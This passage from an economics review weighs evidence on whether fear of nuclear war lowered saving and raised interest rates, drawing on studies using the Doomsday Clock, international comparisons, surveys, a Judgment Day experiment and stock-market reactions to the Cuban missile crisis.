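Hendershott and Peek also added the Clock to their own equations for household saving. These equations model the yearly change in saving rather than its level, which guards against inferring cause and effect just because two series drift over time. They control for wealth, income, capital gains, the state of the economy and the share of old people in the population.

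Hendershott and Peek (1984), in *Household Saving*, found that from 1952 to 1982, ten extra minutes to midnight on the Doomsday Clock went with almost one percentage point more saving as a share of after-tax labour income. The estimate was only slightly larger than its standard error, so the true effect could easily be zero, and they called it "weak evidence". In 1989, with data to 1985 and further corrections, they put the effect at 1.3 points. That estimate was 1.84 times its standard error, still a little short of the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance.

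When they used official household saving without most of their corrections, the effect was 4.9 points and highly significant. The corrections removed nearly three-quarters of it. This is a serious problem for studies based on the official figures, including Slemrod's, although his estimate for private saving was much smaller than 4.9 points.

The 1989 estimate also depends on a judgement about ageing. In the earlier study, one version of the equation implied that the growing share of Americans over 65 had cut the saving rate by more than 13 percentage points in thirty years. Hendershott and Peek thought this implausible, so they imposed a smaller effect and used it again in 1989.

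Even if these estimates are right, fear explains little of the movement in American saving. Between 1960–61 and 1968 the corrected household rate rose by 4.1 points. In the 1984 equations, the Clock accounts for 0.7 points of that rise. Between 1974–75 and 1981–82 the rate fell by seven points, of which the Clock accounts for half a point and changes in the ratio of household wealth to income account for 3.7. The Clock accounts for none of the fall of almost four points in the 1950s.

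### Treasury bill rates

If fear of war makes people save less, it should also raise real interest rates. Hendershott and Peek (1989), in *Treasury Bill Rates in the 1970s and 1980s*, tested this on the six-month Treasury bill rate, using two readings a year from April 1959 to October 1988. They controlled for expected inflation, economic slack, the budget deficit, monetary policy and the surpluses of the oil-exporting countries. They expected the fall in saving to outweigh any fall in firms' borrowing, because firms need equipment to operate now, while households save for a retirement that may be decades away.

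They found that interest rates were higher when the Clock was closer to midnight. Because they used the logarithm of the minutes, each halving of the minutes adds about 0.6 percentage points to the pre-tax rate, whatever the starting point. A move from twelve minutes to two adds about 1.6 points. In the theory of annihilation, this means the hazard rate also rises by 1.6 points, which is believable given how many people told pollsters they expected war.

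The average real after-tax interest rate was 4.4 points higher in 1981–84 than in 1979–80. Hendershott and Peek attribute about two of those points to lower saving, including 0.4 points to fear of nuclear war. Most of the rest of the saving effect came from oil exporters, whose surpluses were shrinking.

There are several reasons to doubt even the 0.4. Hendershott and Peek could not distinguish the Clock's effect from zero until they added a new measure of monetary policy. They built that measure partly by comparing the six-month bill rate with the five-year rate, so it is not independent of the bill rate they were trying to explain. Their data also begin too late to include 1951, when most Americans expected a world war but the expected real return on Treasury bills was negative. The abstract of the published version, *Treasury Bill Rates in the 1970s and 1980s* (1992), attributes much of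 the movement in rates to the new monetary measure and omits nuclear fear, which featured in the 1989 abstract.

### Comparing rich countries

Slemrod next compared countries in the same years, which avoids the problem of drifting series and the need to use the Clock. His 1988 study covers twenty members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1981 to 1984. He measured fear as the share of people with an opinion who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. He controlled for income growth, the numbers of old and young people, the generosity of public pensions and the share of older men still working.

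Each additional ten percentage points of the population expecting war was associated with a private saving rate 4.1 points lower. Slemrod's 1990 article, which covers nineteen countries, gives the same figure.

The largest countries fit the pattern well. Americans were the most fearful and saved 9.6% of private income, while the Japanese were less fearful and saved 19.3%. Many smaller countries do not fit. Sweden's private saving rate was 9.5%, almost the same as America's, although only 30% of Swedes expected war, compared with 54.5% of Americans. Canadians were more fearful than most Europeans and saved more than most of them.

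The result therefore depends heavily on how much weight each country gets. Slemrod gave larger countries more weight, reasoning that chance affects their national averages less. When he weighted every country equally, the effect fell from 4.1 points to 2.2, with a standard error of 2.0, so it could easily be zero. The result depends on the larger countries but not on the United States alone, since leaving it out made little difference to the weighted estimate (4.3 points). Adding military spending or national income to the analysis also made little difference.

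The equation's other estimates were unstable too. The economist Martin Feldstein had found in 1980 that ageing, pensions and growth all had significant effects on saving in twelve countries. When Slemrod updated the same equation without fear of war, none of these effects was significant. With so few countries and six explanatory variables, small changes in the data can change the results.

The size of the estimate is the strongest reason not to take it literally. Suppose one person in ten changes from thinking war unlikely to thinking it likely, and everyone else saves as before. For national saving to fall by 4.1% of income, each person who changed their mind would have to cut saving by 41% of their income, assuming they have average earnings. In Slemrod's two-period model with log utility, even a 44% risk of death over thirty years cuts saving by only about 16.5% of first-period income.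 An effect of 4.1 points is possible only if the other nine also become much more fearful, without their estimates of the chance of war crossing 50%.

Russett and Slemrod reported that the share of Americans expecting war fell by 23 percentage points between 1983 and 1989. By Slemrod's estimate, this should have raised the private saving rate by more than nine points, roughly doubling it, but no such boom in saving took place.

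The comparison probably reflects both fear and other national differences. People who expect a world war may be less confident about the future in general, and countries also differ in how they tax saving and how easily households can borrow. Slemrod cites Stewart and Venieris (1985), who found that social and political instability lowers saving in developing countries.

In an unpublished 1985 Yale paper, Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey had already looked for the effect in several advanced countries. Slemrod reports that they found no consistent relation between national saving and fear of war. They did find a relation among individual Americans, and argued that data on individuals were better suited to the question.

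### After 1991

The Clock has since moved far outside the range that Slemrod studied. The *Bulletin* set it at seventeen minutes to midnight in 1991, as the Cold War ended, then moved it to nine in 1998, seven in 2002, five in 2007 and two in 2018. In January 2026 it set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight. If Slemrod's estimate of 0.17 percentage points a minute still held, the change since 1991 would have lowered the private saving rate by about 2.6 points.

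The official American personal saving rate, which covers households but not companies, allows a rough comparison. The relation seemed to hold from the early 1990s to 2005, when the Clock moved ten minutes closer to midnight and the saving rate fell from roughly 8 or 9% to about 3%. That is several times the fall that Slemrod's estimate implies, so the Clock could explain only a small part of it. House and share prices also rose strongly then, and in Hendershott and Peek's equations people save less when their wealth grows faster than their income.

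The relation then broke down. Between 2005 and 2019 the Clock moved five minutes closer to midnight, to two minutes, but the household saving rate more than doubled, to about 7% of income. The rate began to rise around the financial crisis of 2008, when households lost wealth and found it harder to borrow. In 2020 it jumped above 15%, because people spent less during the pandemic and the government sent them money. By the mid-2020s it had fallen back to around 5%, with the Clock at about a minute and a half.

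The Clock's later settings are also a poorer measure of nuclear danger than the earlier ones. The *Bulletin* began taking climate change into account in 2007 and has since added other threats, including new technologies. A household could accept the Clock's 2026 setting without thinking that nuclear war was any more likely than in 1984.

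## Surveys and experiments on individuals' saving

National figures can't show whether the people who feared nuclear war were the ones who saved less, but surveys of individual Americans suggest that they were. In more recent evidence from Europe, by contrast, households that become more worried about current wars spend less, probably because they expect to live through those wars and be poorer. The most extreme case is an experiment with people who were sure that the world would end on a particular day. Nearly all of them treated money payable after that day as worthless.

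### Americans who feared war saved less

Russett and Lackey used data on individuals from the US National Election Survey, an academic survey of voters. Slemrod reports their finding that, among people who saved anything, those who were more afraid of nuclear war saved less, and that the relation was statistically significant.

Looking only at savers leaves out people who were too poor to save, so the result is not just a contrast between the poor and the comfortable. But if fear led some people to stop saving altogether, the comparison also leaves out the people fear affected most. The true effect could then be larger than the one Russett and Lackey found.

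The National Election Survey exists to study voting, so they had to work with whatever it happened to ask about war and money. Russett and Slemrod designed their own survey instead, and carried it out by telephone in April and October 1990. They asked people how likely they thought nuclear war was, and compared the answers with three outcomes:

- whether the person was saving or "dissaving", which means spending more than their income
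- how the person's saving had changed
- how much the person planned to save, relative to what they were saving already

More fearful people were less likely to be savers, the change in their saving was less favourable, and their saving plans were less ambitious relative to what they already saved. All three relations were statistically significant and in the direction the theory of annihilation predicts. Fear still had an independent effect when Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

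The second and third outcomes are the most useful because they compare people's saving with their own saving at another time. Natural impatience lowers a person's saving every year, so it could explain why someone spends more than he earns, but not why he saves less than he used to or plans to save less than he does now. A lifelong low income can't easily explain those changes either.

### What else could explain it

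A recent misfortune, such as losing a job, could make someone save less than last year and also feel gloomier about everything, including the chance of war. This is a real worry for the October survey. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and Gorodnichenko and Coibion (2025), in *When Foreign Wars Abroad Hit Wallets at Home*, write that American consumer confidence then collapsed and helped to tip the economy into recession. So by October, Americans had new reasons both to fear a war and to be short of money. The April survey came too early to be affected by the invasion.

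General pessimism is the most obvious rival explanation, but its effect on saving depends on what people are pessimistic about. Someone who expects his own income to fall has a reason to save more now, so financial pessimism should work against Russett and Slemrod's finding. Fatalism is a better candidate, because someone who thinks things go wrong whatever he does might both expect a nuclear war and see no reason to save.

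Russett and Slemrod's psychological controls should remove some of this, but how much depends on how well a few telephone questions can measure a person's outlook. Suppose fatalism has a correlation of 0.4 with fear of war and −0.3 with saving, and fear itself has no effect on saving. Fear and saving will still have a correlation of 0.4 × −0.3, or −0.12. If half of the variation in people's answers about their outlook reflects fatalism and the other half is noise, controlling for those answers shrinks the correlation only to −0.064, which is just large enough to be statistically significant in a sample of 1,000 people. So good psychological questions make fatalism a less likely explanation, but a significant result after controlling for them does not rule it out.

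The date of the surveys adds to this problem. Fear of war was common in 1983 but much less so by 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell. People who still expected a nuclear war in April 1990 did so despite most of the news they saw, and they may have differed from their neighbours in many other ways.

Low saving may also have come first, since people who had not saved might cite the threat of nuclear war as an excuse. Controlling for income, age and outlook does not rule this out.

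People forget what they saved, and they may not know whether to count pension contributions or mortgage repayments. If these mistakes are unrelated to their fear of war, they make a relation between fear and saving harder to detect but don't create a false one. The same is true when people answer the question about war more or less at random. Errors could produce a false relation only if frightened people also described their finances as worse than they were, which some gloomy people may do.

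These surveys are better evidence than the national regressions because they do not rely on the Doomsday Clock or on a handful of country averages. Fear of nuclear war seems more likely than not to have reduced some Americans' saving. But the surveys only measured the fear people already had. To test what fear does, a researcher has to change how afraid people are, or at least what they are asked to imagine.

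### Europeans who imagined a longer war

Gorodnichenko, Georgarakos and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Risk on Consumer Expectations and Spending*, used the European Central Bank's monthly survey of households in eleven euro-area countries. In September 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, they asked people to suppose that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East would last for a certain length of time, chosen at random. In the later surveys, the options were three months, fifteen months, or three years and possibly longer. People then said how this would affect prices, growth, taxes, their own finances and several other things over the next twelve months.

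The survey assigned scenarios at random, so each group should contain about the same share of pessimists, impatient people and poor people. Differences between the groups' answers must therefore come from the scenarios. Gorodnichenko and colleagues used imagined scenarios instead of real information because three-quarters of respondents were already paying at least some attention to the wars, so little real information would have been new to them.

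A longer war made people expect a worse economy. People were almost 50 percentage points more likely to expect higher prices, and nearly 40 points less likely to expect higher growth, if the war lasted three years or more than if it was the shortest war. They also expected more unemployment, lower share prices, more government debt and higher taxes, and they expected to be worse off themselves. Expectations about their own finances worsened more among households that could cover an unexpected bill of one month's income.

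The longer the war, the less likely people were to expect their own consumption to rise. This is the paper's main experimental result about behaviour, but Gorodnichenko and colleagues' measure of consumption probably exaggerates it. They asked people only in December 2024 whether they would spend more or less money. If prices rise, a household can spend more money and still consume less. So the researchers used each person's answers about spending and prices to infer whether they expected to consume more or less, and dropped people whose answers left this unclear, such as those who expected both spending and prices to rise.

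Under that rule, nobody who expected higher prices could count as raising consumption. Those who planned to spend the same or less were counted as cutting consumption, and those who planned to spend more were left out of the sample, however much more they planned to spend. Since the longer wars made far more people expect higher prices, they would have reduced the share of people with rising consumption even if nobody had changed their spending plans. Part of that reduction is real, because the same money buys less when prices go up, but it isn't evidence that people decided to hold back.

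### What worried households bought

The same households' reports of what they actually bought are better evidence of holding back. In December 2024 and March 2025, Gorodnichenko and colleagues asked people how concerned they were, from 0 to 10, about the effect of geopolitical events on their household's finances. They compared each household with itself at the two dates, which removes the effect of permanent traits such as a gloomy temperament. The table shows the change associated with each extra point of concern.

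| Purchases | Change per extra point of concern | Share of households buying (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday goods and services | −0.7% | – |
| Durable goods | about −4.5% | – |
| Any big-ticket item, such as an appliance or furniture | −1.2 points | 20.8 |
| A luxury item | −0.3 points | 3.5 |
| A car | −0.1 points (not significant) | 3.2 |
| A holiday | +0.8 points | 18.0 |

Average concern rose from 5.7 to 7.1 between the two surveys. If the estimates are right, that rise alone would have cut everyday spending by about 1% and spending on durable goods by about 6%.

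Gorodnichenko and colleagues argue that the rise in concern came from outside the European economy, since Russia roughly tripled its attacks on Ukrainian cities in those months. That argument is reasonable, but by their description, these regressions adjusted for fixed differences between households and not for differences between December and March. Concern was higher in March for nearly every group they list, so anything else that changed between the two dates, such as the end of the Christmas shopping season, could look like an effect of concern.

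The calendar may also explain the odd result for holidays, since many Europeans book their summer holidays in the first months of the year, with or without a war. Gorodnichenko and colleagues suggest instead that worried people needed a break from stress, or felt that "you only live once". They cite work by Slemrod and by Russett and Slemrod as evidence that fear of nuclear war had a similar effect. If they are right, the holiday result slightly supports the theory of annihilation, which the rest of the data contradict.

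### Why the sign is different

Americans who feared nuclear war saved less, while Europeans who worried about current wars spent less. Both findings can be right because the two groups feared different things. A European who imagines three more years of war in Ukraine expects to survive it, but with higher bills, higher taxes and perhaps no job, so a euro saved now will be worth more to him then.

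The question about concern also led people to think about futures in which they survived, because it asked about their household's finances over the next twelve months. Someone who mainly feared being killed might have reported little concern. We can therefore learn little from the European study about people who expect annihilation.

A household that cuts spending does not necessarily save more, because its income may be falling too. A household that puts off buying a refrigerator has more money in the bank, but in Hendershott and Peek's corrected figures, which count durable goods as saving, it has saved no more than before. It may only be waiting until the outlook is clearer. Everyday spending fell as well, which makes precautionary saving a plausible part of the explanation. People who expect higher prices also have a reason to buy durable goods before prices rise, but worried households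 still bought fewer of them.

As in the 1986 polls on fear of a world war, people nearer the likely battlefield were not the most worried. In December 2024, concern was highest in Greece and Portugal, at 6.8 out of 10, compared with 5.1 in Germany and 5.2 in Finland, which has a long border with Russia. The gap between countries had mostly closed by March.

### A German experiment on war at home

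*War risk and household financial decisions* (Gründler and Wochner, 2025) describes an experiment that is closer to the question about nuclear war, because it was designed to change people's beliefs about a war in their own country. In early 2025 the two economists asked experts how likely Germany was to be involved in such a war within five years. They planned to show a pessimistic expert's forecast to about half of 1,000 to 1,100 Germans and an optimistic expert's forecast to the other half. Participants would estimate the likelihood themselves before and after seeing the forecast, answer questions about saving, spending and investment, and take a second survey about a week later.

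The next step is to divide the difference in saving between the two groups by the difference in their beliefs. Suppose the average estimate is 25% among people shown the pessimistic forecast and 20% among those shown the optimistic one, and the share who plan to save more is two percentage points lower in the pessimistic group. Each extra percentage point of perceived risk would then lower that share by 0.4 points. Gründler and Wochner also planned to measure people's impatience and risk aversion, the two traits that matter most in the theory.

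The sample is small for this purpose. If about half of people plan to save more, two groups of 525 can reliably reveal a difference of about nine percentage points, but not one of two points. People given a forecast of "war" could also imagine anything from drone attacks to a nuclear exchange, so the opposite motives for saving could cancel out in the average. The August 2025 registration gives January 2027 as the trial's end date and contains no results.

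### Five dollars now or $500 after the end of the world

Researchers can't ethically persuade a random group of people that they are about to die, but in 2011 the American radio preacher Harold Camping persuaded his followers that the world would end that year. Camping ran Family Radio, a Christian network with 164 stations and relays in the United States. He taught that on 21 May, Judgment Day, God would take the saved to Heaven, and that everyone else would suffer on a ruined Earth until God destroyed it on 21 October. Money would be useless to both groups after 21 May, so believers had as little reason to save as if they expected to die that day.

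Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, tested whether Camping's followers would act on his prediction of Judgment Day. On two Sundays in May, days before the predicted date, they set up a table outside his Bible study in Alameda, California, and offered people a choice between $5 now and a larger sum in four weeks. For comparison, they made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists in San Francisco, who also expect a Judgment Day but do not claim to know when it will come.

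Each person saw a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew a ball. If the person had circled the amount on it, they received a cheque for that amount, dated four weeks ahead. Otherwise they received $5 at once. Since the ball alone set the amount, people had nothing to gain by hiding their real preferences.

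Half of the 29 Adventists would wait four weeks for $7 or less. Of the 23 followers of Camping, 22 would not wait even for the largest sums on offer, and the other wanted at least $200. The Adventists' answers give an estimate of how much people want for an ordinary four-week wait. If $7 is enough, someone who prefers $5 now to $500 later must think there is at most a 1.4% chance (7 in 500) that the later money will be of any use, and so must be at least 98.6% confident in the prophecy. Most of the followers likewise said in the questionnaire that they were certain.

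The test was also harder to fake than a survey, because people chose privately and gave up real money. The researchers considered whether they had recruited only zealots, but thought it more likely that the most zealous were underrepresented, because some of the strictest members refused to take part in what looked like gambling or work on the Sabbath. Several participants said they were making other material decisions because of the date, and newspapers reported that some believers had emptied their bank accounts or closed their businesses.

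The stakes were modest, however. According to Augenblick and colleagues, a person willing to wait for any amount above $5 could expect $79 if the choice counted. The choice had a 50% chance of counting for some participants and 6% for the rest. A follower who refused to wait gave up about $37 on average in the first group and less than $5 in the second, if the world did not end. Followers refused equally often in both groups, but there were so few of them that the researchers could have missed a difference.

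Some of them may also have refused the money to protect their faith. In Augenblick and colleagues' model, believers expect salvation only if they believe completely. A follower with private doubts might then turn down $500 because accepting it would mean admitting those doubts and perhaps losing his place in Heaven. If so, the 98.6% figure overstates how likely he thought the end was. People who feared nuclear war had no such reason to hide doubts from themselves.

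The experiment shows that ordinary people can understand that money will be worthless after the world ends, and that they act on this with their own money when they are sure of the date. So if fear of nuclear war had little effect on saving, the reason is unlikely to be that people don't understand this.

Fear of nuclear war was much weaker than this and not tied to a date, so the Adventists are a closer match. On average they gave Judgment Day about a 40% chance of coming within their lifetimes, similar to the one-in-three chance of nuclear war that people gave in the Pittsburgh survey of the early 1980s. Yet the Adventists chose between $5 now and a larger sum in a month much as people in ordinary laboratory studies do.

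That is what the theory predicts. A 40% chance spread over forty years is about 1.3% a year, or 0.1% in four weeks. It should raise the price of waiting from $7 to $7.01, a difference no experiment of this kind could detect. Even someone who gave annihilation a 50% chance within ten years should have asked for only $7.04. But the same person should want twice as much as someone with no fear if the money is payable in ten years. Fear of nuclear war should therefore have affected pensions and other long-term saving far more than choices about the next month. A survey that covers only whether people are currently saving could miss much of this effect.

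## Share and bond prices during the Cuban missile crisis

Investors have more reason than most survey respondents to judge a danger carefully, because they lose money if they get it wrong. The Cuban missile crisis is the clearest test of how they judged the danger of nuclear war, because the public learned of the crisis in one evening and the worst passed within a week. American shares fell 2.63% on the first trading day, and shares of firms in the cities the Soviet Union was most likely to bomb fell a little more than the rest. So investors probably did allow for a nuclear war, at least one that the country would survive, but share prices can't show how much they feared annihilation.

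### From the address to the end of the quarantine

The American government discovered the missile sites on 14 and 15 October 1962 and kept the discovery secret for a week. The table covers the period from Kennedy's address to the end of the quarantine, his naval blockade of weapons shipments to Cuba. It follows Finer's chronology and the newspaper reports he cites.

| Date | Event | Markets |
|---|---|---|
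| 22 October | Rumours spread during the day; Kennedy speaks at 7 p.m. | Shares fall early, then rally |
| 23 October | First trading day after the address | Shares fall 2.63%; Treasury yields barely move |
| 24 October | News arrives that Khrushchev has written to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, promising not to act rashly | Shares rebound in the last minutes of trading |
| 25 October | The standoff continues | Shares fall in lighter trading |
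| 28 October (Sunday) | The Soviet government announces that it will remove the missiles | Closed |
| 29 October | First trading day after the announcement | Shares begin a long rise |
| 8 November | The Pentagon publishes photographs showing the removal of the missiles | By 12 November shares are rising in heavy trading |
| 20 November | Kennedy ends the quarantine | The rise continues into the following year |

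The fall on 23 October, the day after Kennedy's address, was large but not exceptional. On 28 May the market had lost 6.95%, for reasons that the journalist John Brooks called unfathomable. *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) ranks 23 October as the fourth-worst day for the S&P 500 index of American shares in the first half of the 1960s, behind two days in May and June 1962 and the day of Kennedy's assassination. The paper also quotes Dan McCrum of the *Financial Times*, who put the whole fall at about 7%, mostly recovered by the time Khrushchev gave way.

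Bond investors hardly reacted. The yield on four-week Treasury bills fell by about 0.005 percentage points on 23 October, and the next morning's bond column in the *New York Times* had a headline about the quick success of a new American Telephone offering. Accounts of the mood among shareholders differ. The *Times* later described a "near-panic", while *The Economist* published an article that week titled "Well short of panic".

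Investors in some industries were preparing for a war economy. Shares in toy makers fell 8.8% on 23 October and those in construction firms fell 6.1%, while steel companies gained 1.4% and aircraft makers 0.6%. Kennedy had told Americans to expect a long period of sacrifice, and the press was discussing what a war economy would mean. The gap between the five weakest and the five strongest industries narrowed sharply after Khrushchev's letter and had closed by the end of trading on 29 October. Part of the 2.63% fall probably had nothing to do with fear of nuclear destruction, since a long conventional mobilisation, like the one during the Korean War, would also have hurt toy makers and construction firms.

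### The United States, Canada and Mexico

Burdekin and Siklos compared the American stock market with those of Canada and Mexico, whose share indices they collected by hand from old newspapers. Canadian shares fell 1.78% on 23 October, after the prime minister said the previous evening that the missile bases threatened Canada's major cities. They fell by more on eleven other days in those years. Mexican shares rose.

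The two economists then looked for breaks, meaning dates on which the statistical behaviour of returns changed. They modelled each day's return using the previous day's return, the change in the gap between ten-year and five-year interest rates, and a measure of uncertainty. They used a standard test to find the dates on which these relationships changed, rather than choosing the dates themselves. With data for 1962 alone, the test identified 23 October for the United States.

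With data for 1962 to 1965, however, the only American break is in June 1962. Neither Canada nor Mexico has an October break in either period. Of 38 individual American shares, only three have a break during the crisis, all on 25 October.

Burdekin and Siklos also tested whether returns were lower on average between 16 and 28 October, and at first found no effect in any of the three countries. They did find one for the United States when they used a model that allows for calm and turbulent spells in the market. Returns there were 0.38 percentage points a day lower during the crisis, or about 3.4% over nine trading days. But the public did not know about the missiles on the first four of those days.

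Burdekin and Siklos found a stronger result for the worst days. They used quantile regression, which can estimate how uncertainty affects the cut-off for the worst 1% of returns, whereas an ordinary regression estimates its effect on the average return. The table shows how far the cut-off moves, in percentage points, when their measure of American uncertainty rises by one unit.

| Market | Cut-off for the worst 1% of returns | Cut-off for the worst 10% |
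|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.08 | −0.40 |
| Canada | −1.28 | −0.28 |
| Mexico | −1.07 | −0.38 |

They conclude that the crisis made uncertainty more damaging on the worst days. The table is weak evidence for that. The estimates cover four years, and the worst 1% of the 559 American trading days in the sample is only five or six days. Only one of the worst days in their list, 23 October, fell during the crisis. In Mexico, none of the crisis days is among the twenty worst. So the table may show that very bad days were also uncertain ones, but it doesn't show that the crisis contributed much to this.

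Burdekin and Siklos's measure of uncertainty is also a problem. They describe it as the kurtosis of American returns over three days. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the average. But the kurtosis of any three numbers around their own average is always 1.5, so this measure would never change. They must have calculated it differently, but they do not explain how. If the three days include the day whose return they are trying to explain, a large fall on that day could also raise the measure by itself.

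### Firms in the likely target cities

Finer's test was better because he compared different firms on the same day. If investors feared nuclear war, share prices should have fallen most at the firms that a war would damage most.

Both experts and the public thought big cities were in the most danger. A subcommittee of the National Security Council, which ran secret war games for the president, predicted that the Soviet Union would strike large cities as well as bomber and missile bases. In a 1951 Gallup poll, Americans expected the largest and most important cities to be hit first, especially New York. Finer used annual reports to find the headquarters of 601 firms on the New York Stock Exchange. Of these, 387 were in the ten most populous urban areas (207 around New York) and 214 were elsewhere.

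The location of a firm's headquarters is only a rough guide to what the firm would lose, since its factories and customers may be hundreds of miles away. This imprecision should make the two groups look more alike, so any difference between them is more telling.

On 23 October, the big-city firms fell 0.78 percentage points more than the others. Finer adjusted for industry and for three characteristics that usually affect returns: how closely a share follows the market, the size of the firm, and how cheap its shares are relative to the book value of its assets. This reduced the extra fall to 0.73 points, almost four times its standard error. On 22 October, when the market fell on rumours, the two groups did equally badly.

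The extra fall was 0.99 points among the larger half of firms. It was only 0.30 points among the smaller half, which could easily be chance. Finer's explanation is that investors already knew where the famous companies were located but had never looked up where the others were.

The result does not depend on New York. The table shows the extra fall in some individual areas. The state figures come from a separate comparison that sorts firms by state or group of states.

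| Headquarters | Firms | Extra return on 23 October (points) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 7 | −3.15 |
| Boston | 7 | −2.09 |
| Detroit | 26 | −1.01 |
| New York | 207 | −0.78 |
| Chicago | 56 | −0.69 |
| Philadelphia | 33 | −0.24 (not significant) |
| Pittsburgh | 19 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Florida | 6 | −3.22 |
| Texas | 15 | −1.88 |
| Eight states with heavily targeted bases | 10 | −0.01 (not significant) |

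The results for Florida and Texas fit the idea that investors considered distance from Cuba, although a conventional war in the Caribbean would also have hurt business in Florida. The results for the states with bases do not fit it, and the war games predicted heavy attacks there, but ten firms are too few to show whether investors overlooked the danger.

The main result is unlikely to be due to chance. Finer assigned the big-city label to firms at random 1,000 times and never got a gap as large as 0.73 points. He also estimated the gap on each of 1,000 trading days between 1960 and 1964, and the gap on 23 October was the largest. A different method, which estimates hidden influences shared by the stocks, gave gaps of 0.68 to 0.75 points.

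Testing other dates also suggests that the gap was not just a side effect of a falling market. Big-city firms tended to do slightly worse whenever the market fell, but the gap was smaller on 28 May 1962, one of the 1,000 days, even though the market fell almost 7%.

The changes in the gap after 23 October are harder to explain. It shrank on 24 October, after Khrushchev's letter, then widened again until 8 November, despite the Soviet announcement of 28 October. It narrowed sharply only on 9 November, after the Pentagon published its photographs. Investors may have doubted the Soviet promise until they saw proof, and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, warned on 28 October that it was too early to call the crisis over. But the gap between war industries and consumer industries had closed by the end of 29 October. It is hard to see why investors would have stopped worrying about a war economy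 by then but kept worrying about the bombing of New York.

Larger firms in the big cities recovered their losses more fully than smaller ones. Among smaller firms, the gap grew to more than one percentage point and was still there when the quarantine ended. Investors may have been gradually learning where smaller companies were located, but the gap may also have been widening before the address. The one-day result is therefore much stronger evidence than the results from the following weeks.

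### A 9% chance of nuclear war

Finer next asked whether a 2.63% fall was the right size, given what Americans told pollsters. In his model the world is calm, tense or in crisis, and a nuclear war can start only during a crisis. He counted seven crises between July 1953 and July 1965 that involved at least a subtle nuclear threat, the first over the Taiwan Strait in 1954 and the last over Cuba. They lasted 0.30 years on average.

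He had already inferred from polls that investors saw a 15% chance of nuclear war within five years in calm periods and 25% in tense ones. To produce those chances from crises of that number and length, war has to break out at a rate of 0.30 per year of crisis. The chance that a crisis ends in nuclear war is then roughly

$$0.30 \times 0.30 = 0.09.$$

Finer got this 9% by taking the fear of war that people reported in ordinary months, spreading it over the crises, and treating Cuba as an average crisis. It therefore does not measure what investors believed in October 1962. Newspaper reports at the time suggested that investors thought Cuba was more serious than the earlier crises, so the investors' own estimate may have been higher.

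He then calculated the level of risk aversion at which investors with these beliefs would mark shares down by 2.63%. He assumed that an investor had an even chance of surviving a nuclear war, and tried three levels of consumption for the survivors. He also fitted the model to the tiny change in Treasury yields, which let him estimate how much of a Treasury bill's value investors expected to recover after a war.

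| Survivors' consumption, compared with before the war | Risk aversion needed | Part of a Treasury bill's value recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.00 | 65% |
| A quarter | 1.62 | 34% |
| A tenth | 1.41 | 14% |

Economists who explain share prices by the fear of disasters usually set risk aversion between 3 and 6. Investors with the same beliefs and that much risk aversion would have driven share prices down much further. Even 2.00 is generous, because in that version investors care as much about money that reaches their heirs as about money they spend themselves.

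In the model, much of the fall comes before the crisis starts. When a calm period turns tense, share prices drop 4.6%, over 70% more than when the crisis itself begins. An event study that starts on 23 October misses this earlier fall. American shares did decline for months before the crisis, and Burdekin and Siklos think leaked news about Cuba may have contributed. But Kennedy was also in a bitter dispute with the steel industry that spring, and nobody can say how much each contributed to the decline.

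The model also depends on people's willingness to shift consumption over time, called the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. Finer sets it at 2, which is high enough that fear of a survivable war lowers share prices. With the much lower value in Barro's model, the same fear raises share prices relative to earnings. The fall in share prices on 23 October fits Finer's value better, unless it came mainly from the prospect of lower profits in a war economy. Barro notes that share prices tended to be low relative to earnings during major American wars.

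### Why the fall was so small

The simplest explanation is that investors thought war unlikely. Lars Christensen, an economist quoted in FEE's *Can You Short the Apocalypse?* (2017), argued that the market would have dropped "like a stone" if the world had really been on the brink of war. In his view, investors had worked out that neither side would start a war that would destroy them both.

The gap between big-city firms and the rest rules out the extreme version of this, in which investors gave nuclear war no thought at all, but they may still have thought it unlikely. If a nuclear war would have cost a big-city firm a third of its value on top of what every firm would lose, a gap of 0.73 points implies that the address raised investors' estimate of the chance of war by about 2.2 percentage points. If the additional loss was only a tenth, their estimate rose by 7.3 points. Both figures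 would be lower if investors were risk-averse, because they would then react more strongly to the same chance of war. So the gap is compatible with Christensen's argument, but also with a chance close to Finer's 9%.

Investors may instead have underreacted. The historian Ferguson (2008) suggested, in Finer's summary, that they could not work out what a nuclear war would do to the economy, or saw no point in trying. Share prices had also fallen only modestly when Poland and France faced German conquest, by less than a quarter from their peaks, according to research that Burdekin and Siklos cite.

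The weak first reaction among smaller firms supports this explanation. Investors could already have found these firms' addresses in their annual reports, and the Soviet Union had had the bomb since 1949. But investors marked down the shares of larger big-city firms on the first day, so at least some investors could picture which companies a war would hit. Finer also points out that professional fund managers had little reason to prepare for nuclear war. A manager who sold shares before a war that never came would have poor returns and might lose his job, and if the war did come, he might not live to benefit from having sold.

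Investors may also have expected the country to recover, as most Americans did in the survey of December 1963. That best explains the gap, since a firm's being in New York rather than Denver matters only if somebody survives to own it. But it doesn't explain why the whole market fell so little. Finer's model already assumes recovery, and even if a war only halves survivors' consumption, the model produces such a small fall only when investors have unusually low risk aversion.

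The last explanation is that selling was pointless. The Billfold's *The Stock Market Isn’t Worried About Nuclear War* (2017) quotes Spencer Jakab of the *Wall Street Journal* on a school of thought that expects a smaller market reaction to a larger war. If the only possible outcomes are nothing and a global nuclear war, selling shares makes no sense. Finer's results contradict this as a full account of October 1962. If all investors had thought that way, they would have expected shares in New York and Denver firms to be equally worthless after a war, and would have had no reason to prefer either. Some of them must have had a survivable war in mind. They may have feared annihilation as well, but that fear would not have affected the gap between the two firms' shares.

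### Why share prices can't measure the chance of annihilation

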